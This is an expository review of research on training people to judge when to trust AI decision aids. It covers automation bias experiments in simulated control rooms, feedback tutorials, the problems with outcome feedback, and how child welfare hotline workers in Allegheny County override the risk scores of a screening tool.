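During practice, a learner who rejects the AI's answer on every blurred image will nearly always be right. At work, following the same rule would mean rejecting 38 good answers to avoid 16 bad ones. The AI is still just as bad at blurred images, but work includes many more cases that it can handle.

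A better rule is to look again whenever the image is blurred. The worker would then recheck 54 of the 400 cases, which include 16 of the AI's 20 errors. The teacher could also state the tool's real error rate and finish the session with a run of ordinary cases. Both measures would help only if the worker can check the AI's answer. Otherwise, expecting too many errors will lead them to reject good advice.

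Practice doesn't always need to include many AI failures. One may be enough to teach learners that the AI can be wrong, but they need several to recognise which cases it gets wrong.

### When automation fails in training

Most experiments on these questions used simulated control rooms and predate modern language models. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator monitors the oxygen, nitrogen and other systems, diagnoses faults and orders repairs. An automated aid raises the alarm and names a cause. To check this diagnosis, the operator clicks to open the relevant readings, which each stay visible for ten seconds.

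This set-up lets researchers measure how many of the necessary readings an operator opens before accepting a diagnosis, and separately, whether the operator follows a wrong diagnosis. They need both measures because an operator may decide correctly by luck after checking very little, or decide wrongly after opening every reading.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 88 engineering students over two days and tested them on the third day. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the test session. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one.

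Seeing the aid fail early made students check slightly more. Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. The early failure had a much larger effect on whether students followed wrong advice. Only two of the 44 who had seen it followed the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Both differences were statistically significant, although the second is based on only 11 mistakes.

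Only some of these mistakes came from a lack of checking. Six of the 11 students had skipped necessary readings, but the other five had opened them all. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked the students to recall what they had seen. Four of the five could not do so correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth student had understood that the readings contradicted the aid, but could not give a clear reason for following it.

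An earlier experiment in the same paper produced a similar result. Of the 18 people who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

Software that records only whether a learner opened the right screens would therefore pass some people who weren't paying attention. The researchers' questions could also serve as feedback. After a practice case, the learner could state what the readings were and how they fitted the diagnosis, then compare these answers with the record. Manzey and colleagues used the questions only to explain mistakes, so it is unknown whether answering them would prevent any.

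### Learners distrust the part that failed

The aid in these experiments can name the wrong cause of a fault, or it can miss the fault and raise no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and analysed results for 23 of them. They warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then gave a false diagnosis.

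| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| People who failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| People who failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The experience made people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, and they were far more likely to notice the first fault the aid missed. It had no effect on how they treated the aid's diagnoses. Participants opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, with no difference between the groups, and 74% followed the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

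The training did not improve people's checking, but checking still mattered for individuals. People who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues at the same laboratory had earlier given trainees false diagnoses instead of missed faults. They report that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. They conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

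This specificity is partly helpful, because one failure doesn't make people distrust everything a tool does. But many AI tools do several jobs, and practice with one may not help with the others. A worker who has practised finding mistakes in the social service prototype's draft reports, for example, may be no better at questioning its risk assessments.

Another control-room experiment tested people a week after training, which is closer to how a workplace course would operate. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three aids. One was completely reliable, one sometimes gave false diagnoses, and one sometimes missed faults. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a false diagnosis in the test. Training also created differences in trust between the groups, but these disappeared during the test session.

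*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results above are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because exposure to a false diagnosis reduced the share of people who followed another one from 20.4% to 4.5%. The review also finds that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Practice with an aid that always works would probably count as simple practice, and might make people more complacent.

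The share of participants who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies a great deal between experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21% in one earlier experiment from the laboratory and about 75% in another, even though the tasks were similar. The improvement in one simulation may therefore not carry over unchanged to a hospital or a hotline.

### Early failures and late ones

A failure at the start of practice could have a different effect from the same failure at the end. People who first see an AI succeed may become complacent, while those who first see it fail may dismiss it. In the 2012 experiment, students rated their trust in the aid throughout the session, which gives some idea of how long each effect lasts.

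Trust rose slowly among students who began with a run of correct diagnoses, then fell sharply when the aid failed at the end. Among students who saw a failure at the start, trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

Students who had seen an early failure kept opening nearly all the necessary readings to check the aid, even as their trust in it recovered. This is close to what a teacher would want, because the students came to see the aid as useful again and still checked it.

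The number of correct diagnoses before the false one had no measurable effect on errors. Among students without an early failure, six of 22 followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. Complacency may take more than a two-hour session to develop. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually build up over months or years at work.

These results support including at least one failure in practice before real work begins, but they do not show that the failure should come first. The students without an early failure met their only failure during the final test, so the experiment never compared an early practice failure with a late one. Distrust also did little harm in this simulation, because students could use the readings to check whether the aid was right. If a tool's advice is difficult to check, a learner whose trust is lowered for 20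 cases might give good advice too little weight in all of them. It would then be sensible to follow an early failure with enough successes for the learner to see what the tool does well.

### Telling learners how good they are

Feedback can also correct what learners believe about themselves. He and colleagues tested this with a short tutorial in the logic-question experiment described earlier. Participants answered six questions before the tutorial, four during it and six after it. For every question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set and two of the four in the tutorial.

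The tutorial corrected participants' mistakes and showed them the AI's advice next to the correct answer, so they could see when the AI had been wrong. Other participants answered the same four questions without feedback. After each set of six questions, everyone estimated how many of their final answers were right. Those answers depended on both people's own skill and their use of the advice, so the estimate is an imperfect measure of how good they thought they were at logic.

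Among the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average error in these estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The table shows how their performance changed, using the two reliance ratios defined earlier.

| | Underrated themselves (37 people): before → after | Overrated themselves (50 people): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers that were right | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
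| Relative AI reliance | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

The declines were statistically significant, while the improvements fell short of the strict threshold that the researchers had set.

The tutorial may have harmed people who had underrated themselves because it explained mistakes, so people who made few mistakes learned little about their own weaknesses. They did see the AI give bad advice, and He and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered their confidence in it and made them overconfident in themselves. However, participants' ratings of their trust in the AI hardly changed, moving from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

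Much of the pattern could also have appeared without any tutorial. The researchers sorted people by comparing their estimates with their first scores. People who had a lucky first round were therefore more likely to be classed as underrating themselves and would probably have done worse in the next round anyway, while those who had an unlucky one were more likely to be classed as overrating themselves and would probably have improved. This effect, called regression to the mean, would push both groups towards the average, which was 57% across all participants and both rounds, and the groups did move towards each other.

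A fair test would compare these people with others who had misjudged themselves in the same way but didn't take the tutorial. The before-and-after figures cover only people who took it. The randomised comparison, between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who didn't, found no significant overall gain. He and colleagues suggest that the benefits to one group cancelled out the harm to the other, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either group.

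The researchers also found that, among people who had overrated themselves, those whose self-assessment fell most improved most. They calculated that the change in self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the improvement in accuracy. But they defined self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score automatically lowers it. Some of the relationship is therefore arithmetic, and we can't conclude from it that humility made people more accurate.

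He and colleagues recommend tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. For a strong learner, this could mean adding cases that they get wrong and the AI gets right. The case-selection algorithms described earlier could help find these. A weak learner would need fewer such cases and more help in recognising when to keep their own answer.

### A lesson instead of practice

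Employers may prefer a short lesson on how machine learning works, because it takes minutes and needs no practice cases. A paper by He and colleagues describes two experiments on such lessons that Chiang and colleagues had published by early 2023. In one, a brief session explained that a model may perform worse on some kinds of data than others. People who took it relied less on the model when it was given data unlike its training data, where over-reliance had been a problem. In the other, a machine-learning literacy lesson reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but had no effect on those who weren't.

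That second result makes sense if doubting the AI helps only people who have a better answer of their own, as with the exam questions earlier. People new to the task would then need to learn the task as well as the tool's limits.

In the control-room experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the warning was more basic than these lessons. People were told that the aid might fail, but not when. The warning alone did little good, as eight in ten people who had received only the warning failed to notice the first fault that the aid missed. After that one experience, they noticed the second about as often as people who had met missed faults in training. A worker who skips practice may have to learn from a missed fault in a real case.

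## What can learners be taught when no right answer can be checked?

Outcome feedback works for spotting traffic lights in photographs because a photograph either contains one or doesn't, whatever the learner decides. There is no such answer to check when a child welfare worker decides whether to investigate a report of neglect, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, or a doctor chooses patients for a treatment programme. They may later learn what happened to some of the people affected, but that doesn't always show whether the decision was right.

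Years may pass before a child's file shows how things turned out. A teacher can avoid this delay by using closed cases, but other problems remain. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, trace them to the way past decisions shape the data. They distinguish the outcome a decision-maker cares about from the recorded outcome used in its place. For example, a doctor wants to know how much care a patient needs, but developers may train an AI to predict how much the patient's care will cost, making cost the AI's predictive target.

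The AI bases its prediction on records, but the person can also use information the AI lacks, such as what a caller says on the phone. The person's decision may then change both the outcome that matters and the recorded one. Outcome feedback can therefore mislead a learner in several ways.

| Problem | Example | Mistaken lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome is a stand-in | Cost of care stands in for medical need | Patients who receive little care need little care |
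| The decision changes the outcome | Help for a family prevents a foster placement | The child was never at risk |
| The outcome appears only after some decisions | Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they release | Detaining a defendant is never a mistake |
| Past decisions determined whose outcomes appear | Judges release only the most reassuring defendants with long criminal records | A long criminal record matters little |

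The last problem is hardest to correct when the file omits whatever reassured the judges. Statisticians call this confounding when the missing information also affects the chance of re-arrest, and their usual methods can't fully remove it. A learner practising on these files would see many defendants with long records who weren't re-arrested, but not the judges' reasons for releasing them.

Medicine has both kinds of task. A pathologist's grade doesn't change the tissue on the slide, although the answer key may be the opinion of other pathologists. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme affects what happens to them, and may improve their health while raising the cost of their care. Feedback based on cost could make a successful decision look like a failure.

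Most experiments avoid these problems by using simpler tasks. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people making decisions with AI predictions, mostly from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 66 treated the recorded outcome as the real goal, gave the person and the AI the same information, and used decisions that couldn't affect the outcome. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a position paper on AI in medicine, criticizes more recent work for measuring doctors' reliance on an AI, or their performance on the AI's own task, because these measures overlook both ways the AI fails to help and ways doctors use it well.

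### A sound decision marked wrong

Suppose a neighbour calls a child welfare hotline to say that a mother went into hospital that morning and left her two young children alone. The hotline's AI tool uses government records to estimate the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. It gives a low score because the family has almost no history with the agency. But the worker overrides the score and sends an investigator. The investigator finds an aunt to look after the children until their mother recovers, and they never enter foster care.

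A practice program that used foster placement as the correct answer would mark the AI right and the worker wrong. Yet the worker had good reason to send someone, and would have had the same reason if the aunt had turned up by chance an hour later. The tool did not have the phone call, and it predicted an outcome over the next two years, while the worker was worried about that night. The visit may also have prevented a foster placement that would have marked the worker right.

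These mistakes could teach a learner a bad habit. Imagine 100 cases in which workers override a low score and investigate:

| What would have happened without a visit | Cases | Foster placements after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| The child would have entered foster care | 30 | 10 |
| The child would have come to harm but not entered foster care | 25 | 0 |
| Neither | 45 | 0 |

The visits were worthwhile in 55 cases, but the program would mark only 10 of the overrides correct. A learner told that nine in ten overrides were wrong would probably stop overriding low scores.

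Better predictions wouldn't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which people consider what concerns would remain if an AI could predict its target perfectly. A perfect tool would also have given the two children a low score, because they never entered foster care, but leaving them alone would still have been wrong.

The same concern arises with a real tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which shows hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score from 1 to 20. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) note that the workers concentrate on immediate safety, while the tool predicts much later outcomes. They point out that scoring the workers against the tool's target assumes that workers should learn to act as the tool would.

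### Judging how someone decided

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose a different goal for training, critical use, which they tested with novices in child maltreatment screening. They define it as a form of appropriate reliance that depends on how a person decides, mainly on their ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the AI lacks. Unlike the earlier definition of appropriate reliance, this one doesn't require anyone to know whether the AI was right.

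The difference matters when two people reach the same decision for different reasons. One worker might override the low score because of the neighbour's call, and another because they never trust computers. Both would get the same mark from outcome feedback, but a teacher looking for critical use would approve only of the first worker's reasoning. Critical use can also lead someone to agree with the AI, for instance if a caller's account adds nothing that would change the decision.

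To do this well, people have to know what information the AI already has. Suppose a worker raises their estimate of risk because a family has had five previous referrals. If the tool has already taken these into account, the worker is counting them twice. This doesn't happen with the neighbour's call, because the tool has no information about it.

However, critical use is harder to score than accuracy, and it could become an excuse for bad overrides. An AI always lacks some information, so anyone who dislikes its answer can find a reason to reject it. Military instructors have a similar scoring problem with tactical decision games, in which officers read about a situation and draft orders. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games*, explain that assessment is often qualitative, which makes structured feedback difficult. They describe five ways to score the games more consistently,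 including checklists.

Teachers can catch some reasoning errors without knowing how a case ended. A learner may miss an important fact in the file, count the same referrals twice, or dismiss a warning about the next two years because the child is safe tonight. Practice software that records learners' reasons along with their first judgment also makes it harder for them to invent a justification after seeing the AI's score.

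Outcomes can still provide a partial check. Guerdan and colleagues recommend judging both the process and the result, and using several recorded outcomes where possible. A child welfare agency might track new referrals and hospital admissions as well as foster placements. If a worker often ignores high scores and declines to investigate, and many of those children later end up in hospital, the agency should doubt the worker's judgment however good their reasons sound. Outcomes are less useful for identifying unnecessary investigations, because good results after a visit could mean either that it helped the family or that the family didn't need it.

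The objection has some force, and critical use alone would be a poor criterion for passing learners. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment with a way to distinguish justified scepticism about a badly chosen target from a general dislike of algorithms.

One part of critical use, predicting the tool's score, does have answers that can be checked. In a 2022 paper, Kawakami and colleagues proposed but did not test an exercise in which workers guess the tool's score for a case and immediately find out how close they were. This could teach workers what raises or lowers the score, but not when to follow it.

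### Comparing reasons with an expert panel

Teachers can also compare a learner's reasoning with that of experts. Neil Hintze, a New York City fire chief, developed a method for this that others later named ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a short list of options, such as actions to take or signs to watch for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they missed. If the experts disagreed, trainees may see a minority view too.

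The experts do their work in advance, so an agency can train many people without having an expert in the room. Klein and Borders, who both worked for companies involved in developing the method, tested it with Marines. The four scenarios involved encounters with civilians, such as trying to calm a crowd after Marines had accidentally injured three children. Twenty-nine Marines saw the experts' answers after each decision, and 31 worked through the same scenarios without seeing them. Both groups took about three hours.

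Marines who saw the expert panel's answers chose its top option in 46% of decisions in their first scenario and 59% in their last. The comparison group ended at 44%. The difference in the final scenario was statistically significant, but all the Marines who saw the answers came from one base, while about half of the comparison group came from another. Klein and Borders found no difference between the bases within the comparison group.

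In a second test, 30 young army officers did the training on tablets. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58% in an average of 47 minutes. There was no comparison group, and ten of the officers agreed with the experts less at the end than at the start.

When trainees are scored on their agreement with a panel of experts, the scores depend on who is on the panel. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't reflect the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to gain civilians' trust. The five had extensive combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. There may have been good reasons to exclude them, but the scores then measure how far trainees adopted the outlook of the remaining three, not whether that outlook leads to better results. The researchers also didn't score the trainees' written reasons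 or measure their performance on the job.

ShadowBox has since been used to train child welfare workers. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *A New Approach for Aiding Child Welfare Workers Has Surprising Roots* describes pilots in three counties, including Allegheny. The developer's own account, *Critical Thinking in Child Welfare*, describes 23 scenarios based on interviews with experienced practitioners. Small groups of staff discussed scenarios with a trained facilitator over six months. Their test scores rose by an average of 13% from start to finish, but the account mentions no comparison group.

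None of these evaluations involved AI decision support. An agency could adapt the method by adding an AI tool's score to each scenario and asking the panel when they would follow it and why. But a panel that distrusted the tool would teach learners to distrust it too.

### Prompts about what the AI can't see

A simpler approach is to tell people what information the AI lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 664 people who estimated house prices. House prices do have a right answer, so the researchers could check whether this information made people more accurate.

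Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a simple statistical model. The model had no access to three of the facts, which were the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses and saw the real price after each, then estimated the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompts. A second group learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and a third group also saw a reminder with every house.

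The reminders changed how people made their estimates. People with experience browsing houses who saw the reminders relied more on combining the model's prediction with the missing facts. One described starting with the model's price and adjusting it for the bathrooms and materials. Less experienced people who saw the reminders gave more weight to the materials rating, the most informative of the missing facts.

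Neither kind of prompt made people significantly more accurate overall. On average, people in all three groups came about $17,800 closer to the real prices than the model did. Most participants seem to have worked out what mattered without prompts, since 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Holstein and colleagues suggest that prompts may help more when there are many more than eight facts to consider.

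A single prompt at the start made less experienced people less accurate. They knew the model was missing some information, but may not have known how much to adjust for it. Constant reminders seemed to prevent this. One experienced participant who saw only the first prompt used the missing information as a reason to ignore the model altogether. Critics of critical use would worry about this kind of excuse.

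A prompt that only lists missing information may not be enough. For example, the type of heating added very little to the information the model already had, and ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type. The prompts still seemed to encourage less experienced people to use the heating type during practice. They had stopped by the test, presumably because they had seen from the real prices that it didn't help. A hotline worker who gives too much weight to an irrelevant detail has no correct answers to learn from, so a prompt should also explain which missing information matters.

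### Comparing two responses

Learners can also compare their own response with an alternative and then write a better one. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, tried this with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. The study is only an analogy for AI decision support, because the students were learning to talk to patients, not using AI advice to decide a real case. But in therapy, too, a teacher can mark few responses simply right or wrong.

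Students held spoken conversations with patients simulated by a language model. After each conversation, the software randomly assigned them one of four kinds of review. They reflected either on the whole session or on particular things they had said, with or without feedback from another AI model. When students reflected on particular responses with AI feedback, they saw their own words beside the AI's alternative. They considered what they had intended and how their words had affected the patient, then wrote a revised response.

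Students rated this version 5.9 out of 7 for educational value, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole session without AI feedback. Neither of the other versions did significantly better than that baseline. AI feedback therefore seemed to help only when students compared it closely with what they had said.

Students adopted the AI's wording outright in only five of the 17 responses they reviewed with AI feedback. They combined it with their own in ten and kept their original in two. Without AI feedback, they revised five of ten responses. These numbers are small partly because students often skipped the exercise, completing reflections on particular responses after only 16 of 88 sessions.

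It isn't clear that the students became better therapists, and the high ratings they gave aren't evidence that they did. According to an automated measure, their use of strong questions fell in the conversation after they used the version they rated highest. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying techniques that the software didn't measure. The fall could also be due to chance, because it was only just statistically significant and the researchers measured four skills.

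A similar exercise for AI decision support could put a learner's reasons for overriding a score beside the best argument for following it. The learner would have to answer that argument or change their decision. Some learners might just copy the alternative, as the therapy students did in five of their 15 revisions, so the software should sometimes offer a weak argument that they should reject.

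## How do experienced workers disagree with an AI tool?

When nobody can mark a decision right or wrong, a teacher can still compare learners with experienced workers. To do that, the teacher needs to know how experienced workers treat an AI's advice, and especially when they go against it. The most detailed evidence concerns the AFST, the risk score used by hotline workers in Allegheny County. Researchers have analysed records of nearly 12,000 calls and sat beside the workers as they made decisions.

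### From a phone call to a decision

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher or a relative, calls the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener writes down the allegation, works out who lives in the household and looks up their records. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse. For the rest, the county can investigate, which staff call "screening in", or take no further action. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports more than 80 decisions a day.

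The first version of the tool went live in August 2016. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how it produced a score:

1. It collected government records on everyone connected with the call, including past child welfare cases, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health.
2. For each child, one model estimated the probability of a placement outside the home. A second model estimated the probability that someone would report the child again.
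3. It turned each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20 according to rank. A 20 meant that the estimate was in the top twentieth, not that the child had any particular chance of harm.
4. It showed the screener the highest number from either model for any child in the case.
5. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, it added the label "mandatory screen-in".

Suppose a call concerns two brothers. The older scores 12 for placement and 19 for another report, and the younger scores 15 and 14. The screen shows 19 without the label because neither boy reaches 18 for placement. Another family could get a 19 with the label.

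Workers could still decide against a "mandatory" investigation if a supervisor approved. In every case, the screener recommends what to do and a supervisor makes the final decision, so an override in the county's records may reflect two people's judgment. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The tool has changed since then. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates the first version's use from August 2016 to November 2018, when a second replaced it. Later versions dropped the prediction of another report, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The department's 2024 account mentions a third version and none after it. By then, the screen showed a label instead of a number in many cases:

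| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Don't investigate |
| Anything else | – | The number | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says they regularly do. Its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. Most of the research on how workers disagree with the tool predates these rules.

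### A fault that produced wrong scores

During the tool's first 17 months, some of the scores on workers' screens were wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the correct value, so the tool could treat someone as having no history of a certain kind when they did. People's roles in a case also changed as staff learned more. Most errors were small, but some moved a case across the threshold for the mandatory label.

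De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and checked whether workers' decisions followed the score they were shown or the corrected one. Setting up this experiment deliberately would have been unethical. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and cases without a score.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
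| All cases, before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| Mandatory label on the screen | 66% |
| Mandatory label on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, all other cases | About 30% |

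The tool changed which families the county investigated but not how many. Workers overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. The county's 2024 paper cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Workers overrode 43% of the labels that appeared by mistake and investigated the other 57% of those cases. They followed correct labels more often. The 66% investigation rate in the table includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels alone must have been higher. If one label in five was a mistake, for example, it would have been about 68%, 11 points higher than for mistaken labels.

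The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern when the score was too high, except among the highest scores.

The visits that followed partly support the workers' judgment. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families in that middle range, compared with 15% of the others. They didn't know the score, but they may have been reacting to the same family history as the hotline workers.

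In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right data. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and workers' response to the fault doesn't show whether they would notice that. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because workers could still open the correct records.

The results also don't prove that workers noticed anything odd about the scores. Someone who ignored the tool and judged every case on the call and the records would also have matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones. The change after August 2016 suggests that not all workers ignored it. But among families whose correct placement score was 18 or more, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the number itself had caused the rise from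 58% to 71%, the rate should have been lower where the number was too low. The new tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general, or the fault may have affected unusual families, but records of past decisions aren't enough to tell.

These workers had also learned to make decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who had always had the tool would be as good at correcting it.

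### What workers know and what they guess

Researchers had to observe and interview workers to find out why they disagreed with the tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny office when the tool had been in use for about five years. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and observed all but two of them at work. They saw 21 recommendations or decisions made with the tool, so much of their evidence comes from what participants said about other cases.

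Workers relied heavily on details of the call. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was staying with the family. The tool had no information about the visit, and workers sent the case for investigation.

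Workers considered callers' motives too. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and past reports can raise the score. Workers who recognised these "retaliation reports" gave the score less weight. They also asked whether an old risk still applied. One screener dismissed a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life.

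This is close to critical use, except that most workers knew very little about what the tool already took into account. They had learned how to run the tool and read the score. The county had told them little about how the model worked because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

The workers investigated the tool themselves. Screeners bet on what a score would be before running it. Some left a family member out, noted the score, then added the person back and ran it again. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that previous reports and younger children tended to raise the score. Others were only partly right, such as that adding people to a case raised the score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but adding children lowered it.

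Some workers also believed that the type of allegation did not affect the score, although the model had included it since 2018. A worker who believes this may count an allegation twice, by adding it to a score that already reflects it. One worker who knew that it counted tried not to overdo the allegations she or he entered, in case they raised the score unfairly. The county's secrecy had therefore not removed the temptation to adjust the data.

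Unexplained changes in the score made some workers distrust the tool as a whole. One supervisor ran the same case several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. In its 2024 paper, the county listed an onboarding module among its future tasks, along with feedback to screeners on which overrides helped or did harm.

### Pressure to agree

Workers sometimes agreed with the tool for reasons that had little to do with trust. They knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings where it discussed how often workers overrode the mandatory label. Nobody told them of a limit, but they sensed they had exceeded one in some months. Several admitted to investigating families against their own judgment. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

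Overriding the label also took more work because workers had to write an explanation. The tool's designers meant this to make people stop and think, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Any replies tended to be explanations of why the score had been right, and some workers stopped offering feedback. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

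There was also some pressure not to investigate. The caseworkers who carry out investigations complained to one supervisor about needless visits. Kawakami and colleagues watched this supervisor decide against investigating a case with a score of 13. In the records, that decision looks like scepticism about the score, but the supervisor was also trying to reduce the caseworkers' workload.

Workers also questioned the tool's focus on the next two years instead of immediate safety. A supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old skipping school. The family's history with public services might produce a high score, but the supervisor saw no sign that the teenager was in danger. One screener objected that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. Others thought the longer view could be useful but didn't know how to combine it with their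 judgment about immediate safety.

### Workers differ from one another

These reasons mattered more to some workers than to others. One screener hated the tool and thought it should have no role. Another often agreed with the score but said it never changed their recommendation. A third called it little more than a nudge and found it most helpful when undecided about a case. They also thought it could help counter personal bias, for instance when judging a dirty home. All four supervisors used the score when they were unsure about a case, and one screener usually followed it more when in a hurry.

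Workers didn't always describe their own reliance on the tool accurately. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her change a recommendation from no investigation to an investigation after she saw a high score, even though the score was too low for the mandatory label. A survey asking workers how much they relied on the tool would have missed this.

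Workers did agree that scores in the middle of the range, between about 10 and 14, were hard to interpret, and they generally disregarded them. A more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), found the same habit in word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and to particular risk factors and had too little information about the family's circumstances. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but the transcripts contained no evidence that they opposed algorithms on principle.

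### Knowing the job and knowing the tool

If experience explains these habits, it could be experience with the job, with the tool, or both. The hotline staff of August 2016 knew the job but were new to the tool. Five years later, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners, of whom four had never done their current job without the tool, four had, and one was unsure. The published findings don't separate these groups, so they don't show whether learning the job with the tool changes how people disagree with it.

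In a Colorado county, by contrast, workers knew the job but were new to the tool. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors there. The tool also scored cases from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that a child would be removed from home within two years. Three teams each tried it on seven to nine past cases.

The teams had no trouble disagreeing with the score. They tended to set it aside when it clashed with their intuition, although one team reported that a high score had made it take another look at a family's history. They had more trouble interpreting the score, and one team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it". Despite years of screening, they had evidently not learned how to use a two-year prediction when deciding whether to send someone out now.

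Zytek and colleagues then built Sibyl, software that shows which facts raised or lowered a score, and tested it on 13 of the screeners and on 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience. The screeners reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the scientists. One scientist couldn't understand a case description and left the decision entirely to the model. This suggests that people who don't know the job rely on the tool because they have little else to base a decision on. However, the figures are self-reports from two small groups that differed in much more than their knowledge of child welfare, and they don't show which group used the model better.

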